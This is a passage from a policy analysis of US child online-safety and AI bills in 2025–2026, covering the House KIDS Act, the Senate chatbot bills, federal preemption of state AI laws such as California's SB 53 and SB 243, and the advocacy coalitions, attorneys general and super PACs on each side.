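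Brett Guthrie, the committee's Republican chair, and Frank Pallone, its senior Democrat, then negotiated a new text. Tech Policy Press' *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Childrens Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* suggests that they may have wanted to protect the bill from industry lobbying, since Republicans had a very thin majority. The new text overrode only conflicting state laws and let states go further. It did not block state AI laws, a measure that Senate Republicans were expected to take up, according to Politico's *Kids safety package wins House approval*. The House passed the bill by 267 to 117 on 29 June, approving a weaker form of the bargain's child protections without its limits on state AI laws.

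It was weaker mainly because it lacked a duty of care. The text printed in the Congressional Record, available from GovInfo, requires platforms to have "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against four kinds of harm: severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, sales of drugs and other restricted products, and financial deception. It also states that this requirement does not impose a duty of care. Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who sponsored this part, told the House that it also addressed eating disorders and self-harm, but neither is among the four harms listed.

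The attorneys general had objected to the same approach in the earlier bill, because many companies already have such policies and children still get hurt. The House bill does require more than policies in places. Platforms would have to limit features that encourage compulsive use and set those limits to the most protective level for minors by default. The final text also kept clauses protecting encryption, although its managers had dropped another a few days earlier.

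Its chatbot rules are modest. A company would have to tell minors that the chatbot is an AI, give them a crisis hotline when they bring up suicide, and advise them to take a break after three hours. The chatbot could not falsely claim to be a licensed professional. Companies would need policies on sexual exploitation, gambling and drugs, but the bill does not require them to prevent a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, the danger for which the evidence is strongest. It also exempts services whose chat function is "incidental" to their main purpose. Meta might argue that this exemption covers the chatbot inside Instagram, as the exemptions in several state bills would.

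### The bills the Senate committee advanced

On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee approved four bills without recorded opposition: its own version of the Kids Online Safety Act, the CHATBOT Act, the Youth AI Privacy Act and a bill to study AI toys. The committee voted by voice, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, so there is no record of how each senator voted. Casper (2026), in *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills*, reported that Blackburn called the House version of her Kids Online Safety Act "toothless".

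The committee voted 15 to 13 along party lines for a fifth bill, the SCREEN Act, which would require age checks on pornography sites, but too few senators were present for the vote to count. It was the only one of the five bills to meet open resistance in the committee, although age verification had been one of the three things on offer in June.

| Subject | House KIDS Act | Senate committee bills |
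|---|---|---|
| Main duty on platforms | Reasonable policies against four kinds of harm; no duty of care | Reasonable care in designing features, to prevent harms that also include eating disorders, suicidal behaviour and compulsive use |
| Services covered | Social media, with separate rules for games | Social media, games, messaging and video streaming |
| When a platform "knows" a user is a minor | It knew or should have known | It knew, or the circumstances fairly implied it |
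| Chatbots | Disclosure, hotline and break reminder | Parental consent, family accounts, efforts to prevent sexual and suicidal content, notice to linked parents |
| Chatbot data | General privacy rules for minors | No advertising to minors; 30-day limit on memory unless a parent extends it |
| Age checks for pornography | Required | SCREEN Act needs another vote |
| Stronger state laws for minors | Preserved | Preserved by the Kids Online Safety Act |

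The difference between the two main duties matters most for harms that a company's own design may cause. Suppose Instagram keeps recommending extreme diets to a 15-year-old girl. Under the Senate bill, the Federal Trade Commission could ask whether Meta took reasonable care to prevent eating disorders when it designed the recommendations. Under the House bill, the girl could turn off personalised recommendations, but Meta would not need a policy on eating disorders.

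The Senate's chatbot bills also became weaker in committee. The Youth AI Privacy Act lost its private right of action, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). The bill also no longer gives the Federal Trade Commission the power to set limits on chatbot memory. Cruz argued that parents should be able to allow a longer memory, which could, for example, help a child learn a language. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, thought unlimited memory was too risky for children (Liu, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, 2026).

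Cantwell's more serious objection was that the House bill could let social media companies get lawsuits over harm to children thrown out. Broadband Breakfast's *Democratic Senators Oppose ‘Weak’ House Kids Online Safety Act* explains the fear that companies would cite the bill's sentence rejecting a duty of care as proof that states could not impose one either. Pallone told the House that the bill was "a floor, not a ceiling" and that states could enforce their own duties of care.

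The text supports Pallone, since it states that nothing in the act displaces state law on contracts, torts or product liability. But in 2000 the Supreme Court held, 5 to 4, that a federal airbag rule blocked a lawsuit over a car without an airbag, even though the statute preserved liability under state common law. The House clause is more explicit than the one in that statute, so the outcome Cantwell described seems unlikely. Deleting the sentence about a duty of care would make it even less likely.

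### What would happen to two California laws

The proposals differ most clearly in their effects on particular laws, such as California's SB 53 and SB 243. Both laws date from autumn 2025, so the first two rows below show what each proposal would have done if the laws had already been in force.

| Proposal | SB 53 on frontier models | SB 243 on companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Unenforceable for ten years | Unenforceable for ten years |
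| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | Paused for five years if California took the money | Exempt as far as it protects children, unless a court found the burden on AI undue |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Stays in force; the government may sue, and the proposed federal law could override it | Stays in force; the government may sue, but the proposed law would spare its child-safety rules |
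| Bargain of June 2026 | Probably blocked for three years | Depends on the wording |
| House KIDS Act, June 2026 | Survives | Survives |
| Senate committee bills, August 2026 | Survives | Probably survives |

SB 53, a state law on catastrophic risk, is safest if Congress leaves out AI preemption altogether. An exception for child safety would not protect it, and the bills offered in June would not have replaced it, since they dealt with social media, digital likenesses and age checks. The trade would have given campaigners for children new protections, but offered people worried about catastrophic risks nothing in return for the loss of SB 53.

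The June bargain's effect on SB 243 would depend on how the block on state laws was worded. A block on laws about AI development would probably not cover SB 243, which regulates how a company runs a chatbot. A block on all state AI regulation would cover it unless the text exempted child safety. Without that exemption, California's teenagers could lose SB 243's crisis protocol, and the Kids Online Safety Act, written mainly for social media, might not replace it. A bargain made in the name of child safety could therefore leave teenage chatbot users less protected.

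The KIDS Act would leave SB 243 in place and add little to it. Both laws set the break reminder at three hours, so a company could comply with both. The federal rules would matter more in states with no chatbot law.

The attorneys general read the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act as preserving stronger state laws. The CHATBOT Act overlaps more with SB 243, so its effect on that law would also depend on its clause about state law. Cruz did not mention a general block on state AI laws in his summary of the committee's bills.

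### Why groups accepted or refused

State attorneys general wanted a strong federal law that left their own powers intact. Forty of them signed the letter asking the House to adopt the Senate's duty of care and preserve stronger state laws, according to Kelley Drye's *40 State AGs Urge Congress to Adopt Senate KOSA Bill*. A bipartisan group had made a similar request about preemption in November 2024, before the dispute over state AI laws reached Congress. Attorneys general have an institutional interest in limiting preemption, since a broad version would take cases away from them, but they have also brought many of the lawsuits that exposed harm to children.

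Parents and child-safety groups disagreed about how much to compromise. Fifteen children's and medical groups supported the KIDS Act for its privacy rules and safeguards. According to Cantwell, other campaigners thought it was worse than no law. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, answered them in the House by refusing "to tell families to wait for a better political moment".

The June bargain made some of the same campaigners suspicious. Meta reportedly dropped its opposition to Blackburn's package because it included a preemption clause and the app-store age checks that Meta had long supported. One advocate told The Daily Signal (*Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats*, 2026) that any version Meta could accept was probably one the advocate would not want. Meta's acceptance is a reasonable warning sign, though a company may also accept one strict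 law to avoid 50 different ones.

Free-speech groups mostly objected to the child-safety rules the White House would accept in exchange for preempting state AI laws. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, wanted relief from state AI rules but called preemption on these terms a "Pyrrhic victory" because it would restrict Americans' freedom to speak online. David Inserra of the libertarian Cato Institute criticized the Senate's duty of care because it would let the government treat lawful speech as dangerous to minors. No exemption for state laws could make the exchange acceptable to these groups, because they opposed the child-safety bills themselves.

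Civil-rights groups had almost the opposite complaint. The Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology and seven partners pointed out that the Senate bills gave some privacy protection to people under 18 but set no enforceable rules on AI discrimination or transparency for everyone else. If Congress also blocked state AI laws, adults could lose state protections without getting federal ones in their place.

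Industry was divided and got little of what it wanted. NetChoice preferred the House bill to the Senate's but still considered it unconstitutional. CCIA, another trade association, opposed the Kids Online Safety Act and both of the Senate's main chatbot bills, arguing that parents should decide instead. The House bill would not have set a single national standard, and lawyers at Pillsbury warned their clients not to expect one, so a company that mainly wanted to escape state AI laws had little reason to support the KIDS Act on its own.

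### The position in December 2026

Neither package had become law by early December. Cruz said in August that he would seek votes in the full Senate and keep negotiating with the House. The Senate sponsors had already declared the House bill "dead" in their chamber, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms* (2026). Blackburn, the central figure in the bargain, spent the year running for governor of Tennessee.

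Preemption remains unsettled too. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported in late November that EPIC had contested every federal attempt at preemption since the executive order. On 1 December, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, debated the question in Washington with Fiefia, the Utah legislator, and Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA. There was still no comprehensive federal AI law, Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Bills that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

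## Whether the coalitions of the encryption disputes are forming again around AI

Many of the organisations that argued over encryption now argue over chatbots, and most of them have stayed on the same side. The main exception is federal preemption of state AI laws, which groups from both sides have opposed. On 30 June 2025, the day before the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium on those laws, more than 130 organisations sent senators a joint letter opposing the moratorium. At least 25 of them had supported the EARN IT Act, the bill that encryption's defenders feared most. Access Now, Demand Progress and Oakland Privacy, which had opposed EARN IT, also signed, as did the Future of Life Institute, a group that warns of catastrophes from advanced AI.

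### Comparing the letters

The comparison covers EARN IT, the Kids Online Safety Act and two chatbot bills: California's SB 1119 and the federal GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. For each of the first two bills, it uses one letter from supporters and one from opponents, each naming all its signatories. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation published the letter supporting EARN IT (NCOSE, 2023), and the letter opposing it is *Opposition to the Eliminating Abusive and Rampant Neglect of Interactive Technologies Act* (2023). The Anxiety and Depression Association of America published a letter supporting the Kids Online Safety Act (ADAA, 2024), and the letter opposing it is EFF's *Opposition to S. 3663's Threats to Minors' Privacy and Safety Online* (2022). The names of the GUARD Act's supporters come from *Support for the GUARD Act* (2025), a list from Senator Josh Hawley's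 office.

| Letter or list | Names | Also on the EARN IT letter for the same side |
|---|---|---|
| For EARN IT, July 2023 | 256 organisations | — |
| For the Kids Online Safety Act, December 2024 | 174 | 24 |
| For the GUARD Act, November 2025 | 66 | 31 |
| Against EARN IT, May 2023 | 133 | — |
| Against the Kids Online Safety Act, November 2022 | 88 | 53 |

No organisation that signed against EARN IT appears on either of the later lists of supporters. Fourteen organisations supported all three federal bills.

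These counts call for some caution. In the 2024 letter, more than 35 state and local chapters of the American Academy of Pediatrics signed separately, as did 12 branches of the Emily Program, a chain of eating-disorder clinics. NCOSE (2026) leads a coalition of more than 300 organisations, so one organiser could account for much of the overlap among supporters. An organisation that didn't sign may have disagreed, or may not have been asked. The letters also leave out companies that lobby privately. For the GUARD Act's opponents and the California bills, the comparison relies on separate statements and legislative staff's summaries, which are less complete.

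### Charities, parents and conservatives

Most of the 14 recurring supporters fight sexual exploitation or trafficking. One of them, Enough Is Enough, supported Senator Exon's decency amendment in 1995. So did the Family Research Council, which is now on the GUARD Act list. Part of this coalition is therefore older than the disputes over scanning encrypted messages.

The child-safety coalition's aims have changed less than the technology. RAINN, which runs the National Sexual Assault Hotline, supported both EARN IT and the GUARD Act. Its vice president, Stefan Turkheimer, said in NCOSE's statement that no federal law should be necessary "to prevent a computer from having a sexual relationship with a child". The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children signed in support of EARN IT but is not on the list of GUARD Act supporters.

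The Kids Online Safety Act attracted a different coalition that included many doctors, eating-disorder clinics and mental-health charities, because it dealt with depression and compulsive use as well as sexual abuse. Few of them had joined the GUARD list by November 2025, and Common Sense Media and the American Academy of Pediatrics are both missing from it. Fairplay, a group that opposes marketing to children, had helped lead the campaign for the Kids Online Safety Act. In its *Statement on the GUARD Act* (2025), it welcomed the introduction of the GUARD Act but promised only to work with the bill's sponsors.

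Bereaved parents now have much of the moral authority that survivors of abuse had in the encryption debate. The EARN IT letter listed 79 "survivor leaders" alongside the organisations. Before the committee vote on the GUARD Act, more than 400 parents wrote to senators, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies. Maria Raine and Megan Garcia attended the vote.

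Conservative family groups are more prominent than they were in the encryption disputes. The GUARD list includes Heritage Action, Concerned Women for America and the Institute for Family Studies, none of which signed the EARN IT letter. Support for these bills also crosses party lines. Heritage Action and the NAACP, the civil-rights organisation, were among the 408 groups in Fairplay's *Over 400 Groups Urge Congress to Pass Kids Online Safety Act* (2025). Law enforcement is less visible in the letters than one might expect. No police union signed the EARN IT letter, although several anti-trafficking task forces did, and the National District Attorneys Association is on the GUARD list.

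Some signatories also had commercial interests. Covenant Eyes, which supported EARN IT, sells software that monitors pornography use. Marsh Law Firm, which represents abuse victims, supported both EARN IT and the GUARD Act, though only EARN IT would have opened the way to more private lawsuits. On the other side, MEGA sells encrypted storage and Tutanota sells encrypted email. Bria AI, which makes image generators, is the only AI developer on the GUARD Act list and does not appear to have a companion business that the act could hurt.

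### The opponents

The opposition to EARN IT and the Kids Online Safety Act overlapped even more than the support. The ACLU, EFF, Fight for the Future, TechFreedom and the Wikimedia Foundation signed letters against both bills, along with more than a dozen LGBTQ groups and several sex workers' organisations. The EARN IT letter cited FOSTA's effects on sex workers as proof that such bills could silence lawful speech.

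Civil liberties groups have used similar arguments against AI bills. EFF described the GUARD Act as "an age-gating mandate", and Fight for the Future's *A Trojan Horse for Universal ID Checks* (2026) warned of invasive checks on everyone with an account on a service that has a chatbot. Fight for the Future leads a coalition of more than 90 organisations against online identity checks. The ACLU told House members in *Oppose the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act (KIDS Act)* (2026) that it would "score" their votes, meaning that a vote for the bill would count against them in its ratings. This gave some members a reason to vote no that was unrelated to industry.

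Industry groups reach the same conclusion, often in the same words. NetChoice (2026) called the GUARD Act an "identity verification and surveillance regime". The R Street Institute's *Tech-backed think tanks join on letter opposing Senate chatbot bill* reports that R Street and another think tank, ITIF, joined the trade group Chamber of Progress in opposing an earlier chatbot bill, the CHAT Act, because it would endanger families' privacy. The privacy objection is a good one if a bill would make technology companies collect identity documents, even though it comes from allies of companies that already collect a great deal of data about children.

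A dash in this table means that the organisation took no position in the letters and statements compared. It may have taken one elsewhere.

| Organisation | EARN IT | Kids Online Safety Act | GUARD Act | California chatbot bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCOSE | For | For | For | — |
| RAINN | For | — | For | — |
| Heritage Action | — | For | For | — |
| Common Sense Media | — | For | — | For AB 1064 |
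| Encode | — | For | — | For AB 1064 and SB 1119 |
| Alliance for Secure AI | — | — | For | — |
| GLAAD | Against | Against, then dropped its opposition | — | — |
| Oakland Privacy | Against | — | — | For AB 1064, if amended |
| EFF | Against | Against | Against | — |
| Fight for the Future | Against | Against | Against | — |
| NetChoice | — | Against | Against | — |
| CCIA | — | Against | — | Against AB 1064 and SB 1119 |
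| Children's Advocacy Institute | — | — | — | For AB 1064, against SB 1119 |

The clearest changes of position came from LGBTQ groups. Seven national groups dropped their opposition to the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2024, the Washington Blade reported, though they became neutral rather than supporting it. Three of them, GLAAD, GLSEN and the National Center for Lesbian Rights, had signed the 2022 letter. More than 20 other groups stayed opposed, according to The 19th's *Why some LGBTQ groups oppose the current Kids Online Safety Act* (2024). Many of them were in states whose legislatures were restricting the rights of LGBTQ people, and dealing regularly with hostile officials gave them good reason to trust the new safeguards less.

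Common Sense Media's *Kids' Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* shows that the Children's Advocacy Institute supported AB 1064. But a California Senate committee's analysis lists both the institute and the state's Chamber of Commerce as opponents of SB 1119. A count of opponents would miss that the institute, which had backed the stricter AB 1064, presumably found SB 1119 too weak, while the Chamber found it too strong.

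### Why privacy groups split

EPIC signed neither of the opposition letters, and it has since backed some child-safety rules that EFF opposes. But EPIC began in 1994 with a campaign against the Clipper chip, a US government plan for officials to hold the keys to encrypted telephones, so these choices do not mean that it cares less about encryption.

The two groups differ over which danger comes first. EPIC concentrates on companies that collect personal data and design products to hold people's attention, and it wants laws to restrain them. EFF also worries about those companies, but at least as much about the laws, because a rule for minors requires somebody to find out who is a minor and may let officials decide what teenagers can read. If a bill barred chatbots from using teenagers' conversations to choose advertisements, EPIC would see a limit on the use of personal data, while EFF would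 first ask how the company would know that a user is 15.

EPIC and EFF also disagree about speech. EPIC argues that addictive design is a product feature that states may regulate, while EFF is more inclined to treat a platform's choice of which posts to show, or a chatbot's answer, as expression that the First Amendment protects.

A privacy rule that covered everyone would avoid much of this dispute, because nobody would need to check ages. The 2022 letter that EFF published asked Congress for such a rule and objected to tools that would let parents monitor 15- and 16-year-olds. Child-safety framing makes the rule harder to get, since a bill for children needs a boundary between children and adults.

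Oakland Privacy shows that a group can defend encryption and still support rules for chatbots. It opposed EARN IT in 2023 but was willing to support AB 1064 with amendments, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. It later asked for SB 1119 to cover adults too. Its positions on the chatbot bills did not conflict with its defense of encryption, because the bills did not require companies to open messages between two people.

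### State attorneys general

State attorneys general have joined these campaigns and, unlike charities, have the power to demand documents and sue. A new law often gives them more to enforce. In August 2017, 50 of them asked Congress to change Section 230 so that states could prosecute websites. FOSTA partly allowed this the next year.

The attorneys general have been almost as united on AI. NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition Opposes KIDS Act, H.R. 7757, Calls for Stronger Online Protections* (2026) reports that 44 of them opposed the KIDS Act in May, before its managers rewrote it. They objected to preemption and complained that the bill would let platforms do market research on minors if they presented it as safety work, according to the copy from the Hawaii Attorney General (2026).

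The attorneys general have also begun to use complaints about children to pursue conduct that affects adults. Their December 2025 letter to AI companies listed shocking conversations with minors but also treated flattering and delusional answers as "dark patterns", a term for designs that manipulate users of any age. In June 2026 a group of states asked OpenAI for information "on a wide range of topics", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating. Florida had already opened an investigation because a 20-year-old suspected of a mass shooting had exchanged more than 200 messages with ChatGPT, according to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis of SB 1119. Consumer-protection law lets prosecutors widen an inquiry like this without a new statute.

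### Groups concerned with AI risk

Encode is the most active of the newcomers. Sneha Revanur founded it as a teenager in 2020 to oppose the use of an algorithm in California's bail system. It later co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, California's bills on catastrophic risk. Child safety was also a natural concern for a group that students started, and Encode signed the 2024 letter for the Kids Online Safety Act under its old name, Encode Justice, and supported both AB 1064 and SB 1119.

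Encode cites several dangers in opposing preemption, including harm to children online, scams against elderly people and risks to patients. State laws deal with all of them, so a group worried about any one has a reason to defend the states' powers. In The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, Revanur describes a broader aim of making sure that "the most powerful technology ever" develops transparently and responsibly.

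Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, has given a more strategic reason. He expects that once companies have to test chatbots for harm to children before release, legislators will add tests for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. The Alliance for Secure AI, a newer group led by the conservative strategist Brendan Steinhauser, is the only organisation on the GUARD list whose main concern is advanced AI.

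Opponents often ask who funds these groups. The Future of Life Institute got $10 million from Elon Musk in 2015, and in 2021 the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin gave it tokens worth hundreds of millions of dollars on paper. Such money makes it possible to campaign in many states. Both donors have strong views on AI, and Musk owns a company that competes with OpenAI.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

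In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, CANI and several other critics of its plan to become a more conventional company. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time to stop the plan, and Encode had offered the court a brief supporting him. According to The Decoder, OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary told the San Francisco Standard that the company wanted "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations". The groups denied having ties to Musk or Meta.

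OpenAI had a legitimate question, because it would have mattered to the case if a competitor had secretly paid for the opposition. But some of its evidence was weak. It suspected a link to Musk because CANI's chair lived in a house that belonged to a company called Tesla Place. The owners said they had named the company after what the street used to be called. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, also objected that OpenAI had asked for the group's communications about SB 53, which had little to do with who was funding Musk's lawsuit. A small charity has to spend time and money on lawyers to answer such a demand, even if it has nothing to hide.

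The subpoenas concerned OpenAI's structure, not chatbots for children, so they are not evidence of a campaign against child-safety groups. But they made Encode warier of the company just before the two became involved in the same California bills. A few months later, OpenAI's own child-safety coalition recruited charities without making clear who was paying for it.

### The super PACs

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped fund it, and it had raised more than $100 million by late 2025. According to The Decoder, the group says it is fighting a "vast force" that wants to slow AI down and create a patchwork of regulation. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the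 RAISE Act, who later sponsored the state's chatbot law.

The other side has less money. Two former members of Congress, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, set up Public First, a network that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Carson also led Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the four groups behind the June 2025 letter. Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit arm $20 million in February 2026. One of the network's early campaigns supported Marsha Blackburn, the senator who had sponsored the Kids Online Safety Act and helped defeat the moratorium.

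Meta launched one of its own committees, the American Technology Excellence Project, in September 2025 and named three goals for it, including putting parents in charge of how their children use apps and AI. So child safety is an election theme for both supporters and opponents of stricter AI laws. Leaving these decisions to parents suits Meta, which would rather offer parental controls than accept a duty of care.

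### Whether the alliance widens or narrows AI rules

Tegmark believes that child safety opens the way to wider rules. A legislature that accepts independent audits for one kind of AI product has less reason to reject them for another. The opposing view is that legislators have limited time and political courage, and may feel they have dealt with AI once they have passed a popular bill on teenagers and chatbots.

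AB 1064 supports the second view. The bill's first version would have required impact assessments before and after release, outside audits, an incident-reporting system and "nutrition labels" for a range of AI products that children use. The Senate amendments removed the provisions that caused most opposition and narrowed the bill to companion chatbots, according to California State Assembly's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). In CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids* (2025), trade associations thanked legislators for the amendments but continued to oppose the bill, which Newsom then vetoed.

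Yet some of those ideas came back within a year. By June 2026, SB 1119 included risk assessments, independent audits and a way for the public to report incidents, according to the Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis. AI-risk groups want much the same tools for the most powerful models. The final law kept the audits, but it covers only companion chatbots, and mainly their effects on children. In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI welcomed safeguards "tailored to how young people use" AI, which suggests that companies do not see such a law as the start of much broader regulation.

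Britain is a better example of expansion. Its legal defence for testing image generators at first covered child abuse images, and ministers extended it to intimate images of adults before Parliament had passed it. This was easy because the same testers would examine the same software. Expanding from rules on chatbot flattery to rules on a model's knowledge of biological weapons would be a much larger step. In Utah, Doug Fiefia tried to cover both child safety and catastrophic risks in one bill, but the White House still opposed it.

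There is less evidence that child safety draws political attention away from catastrophic risk. California passed SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and SB 243, on companion chatbots, in the same month, and New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, also on catastrophic risk, a year before its chatbot law. Child safety did not crowd out catastrophic risk in either state, but it did not help the catastrophic-risk laws pass either. Congress has passed no law on either subject, and its inaction on catastrophic risk began before chatbots for teenagers became an issue.

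The alliance has achieved most by defending state laws together. The moratorium would have suspended state rules on both child safety and catastrophic risk, so both groups had a reason to fight it, and the child-safety groups brought Republican votes that AI-risk groups could not have won alone. But the June 2025 letter does not show that the child-safety groups would refuse a separate deal. Its signatories rejected the Cruz–Blackburn exemption for child-safety laws partly because its "undue burden" clause would have made the exemption nearly useless. An exemption without that clause would give NCOSE or Fairplay most of what they want from the states and leave Encode with far fewer allies in defending SB 53.
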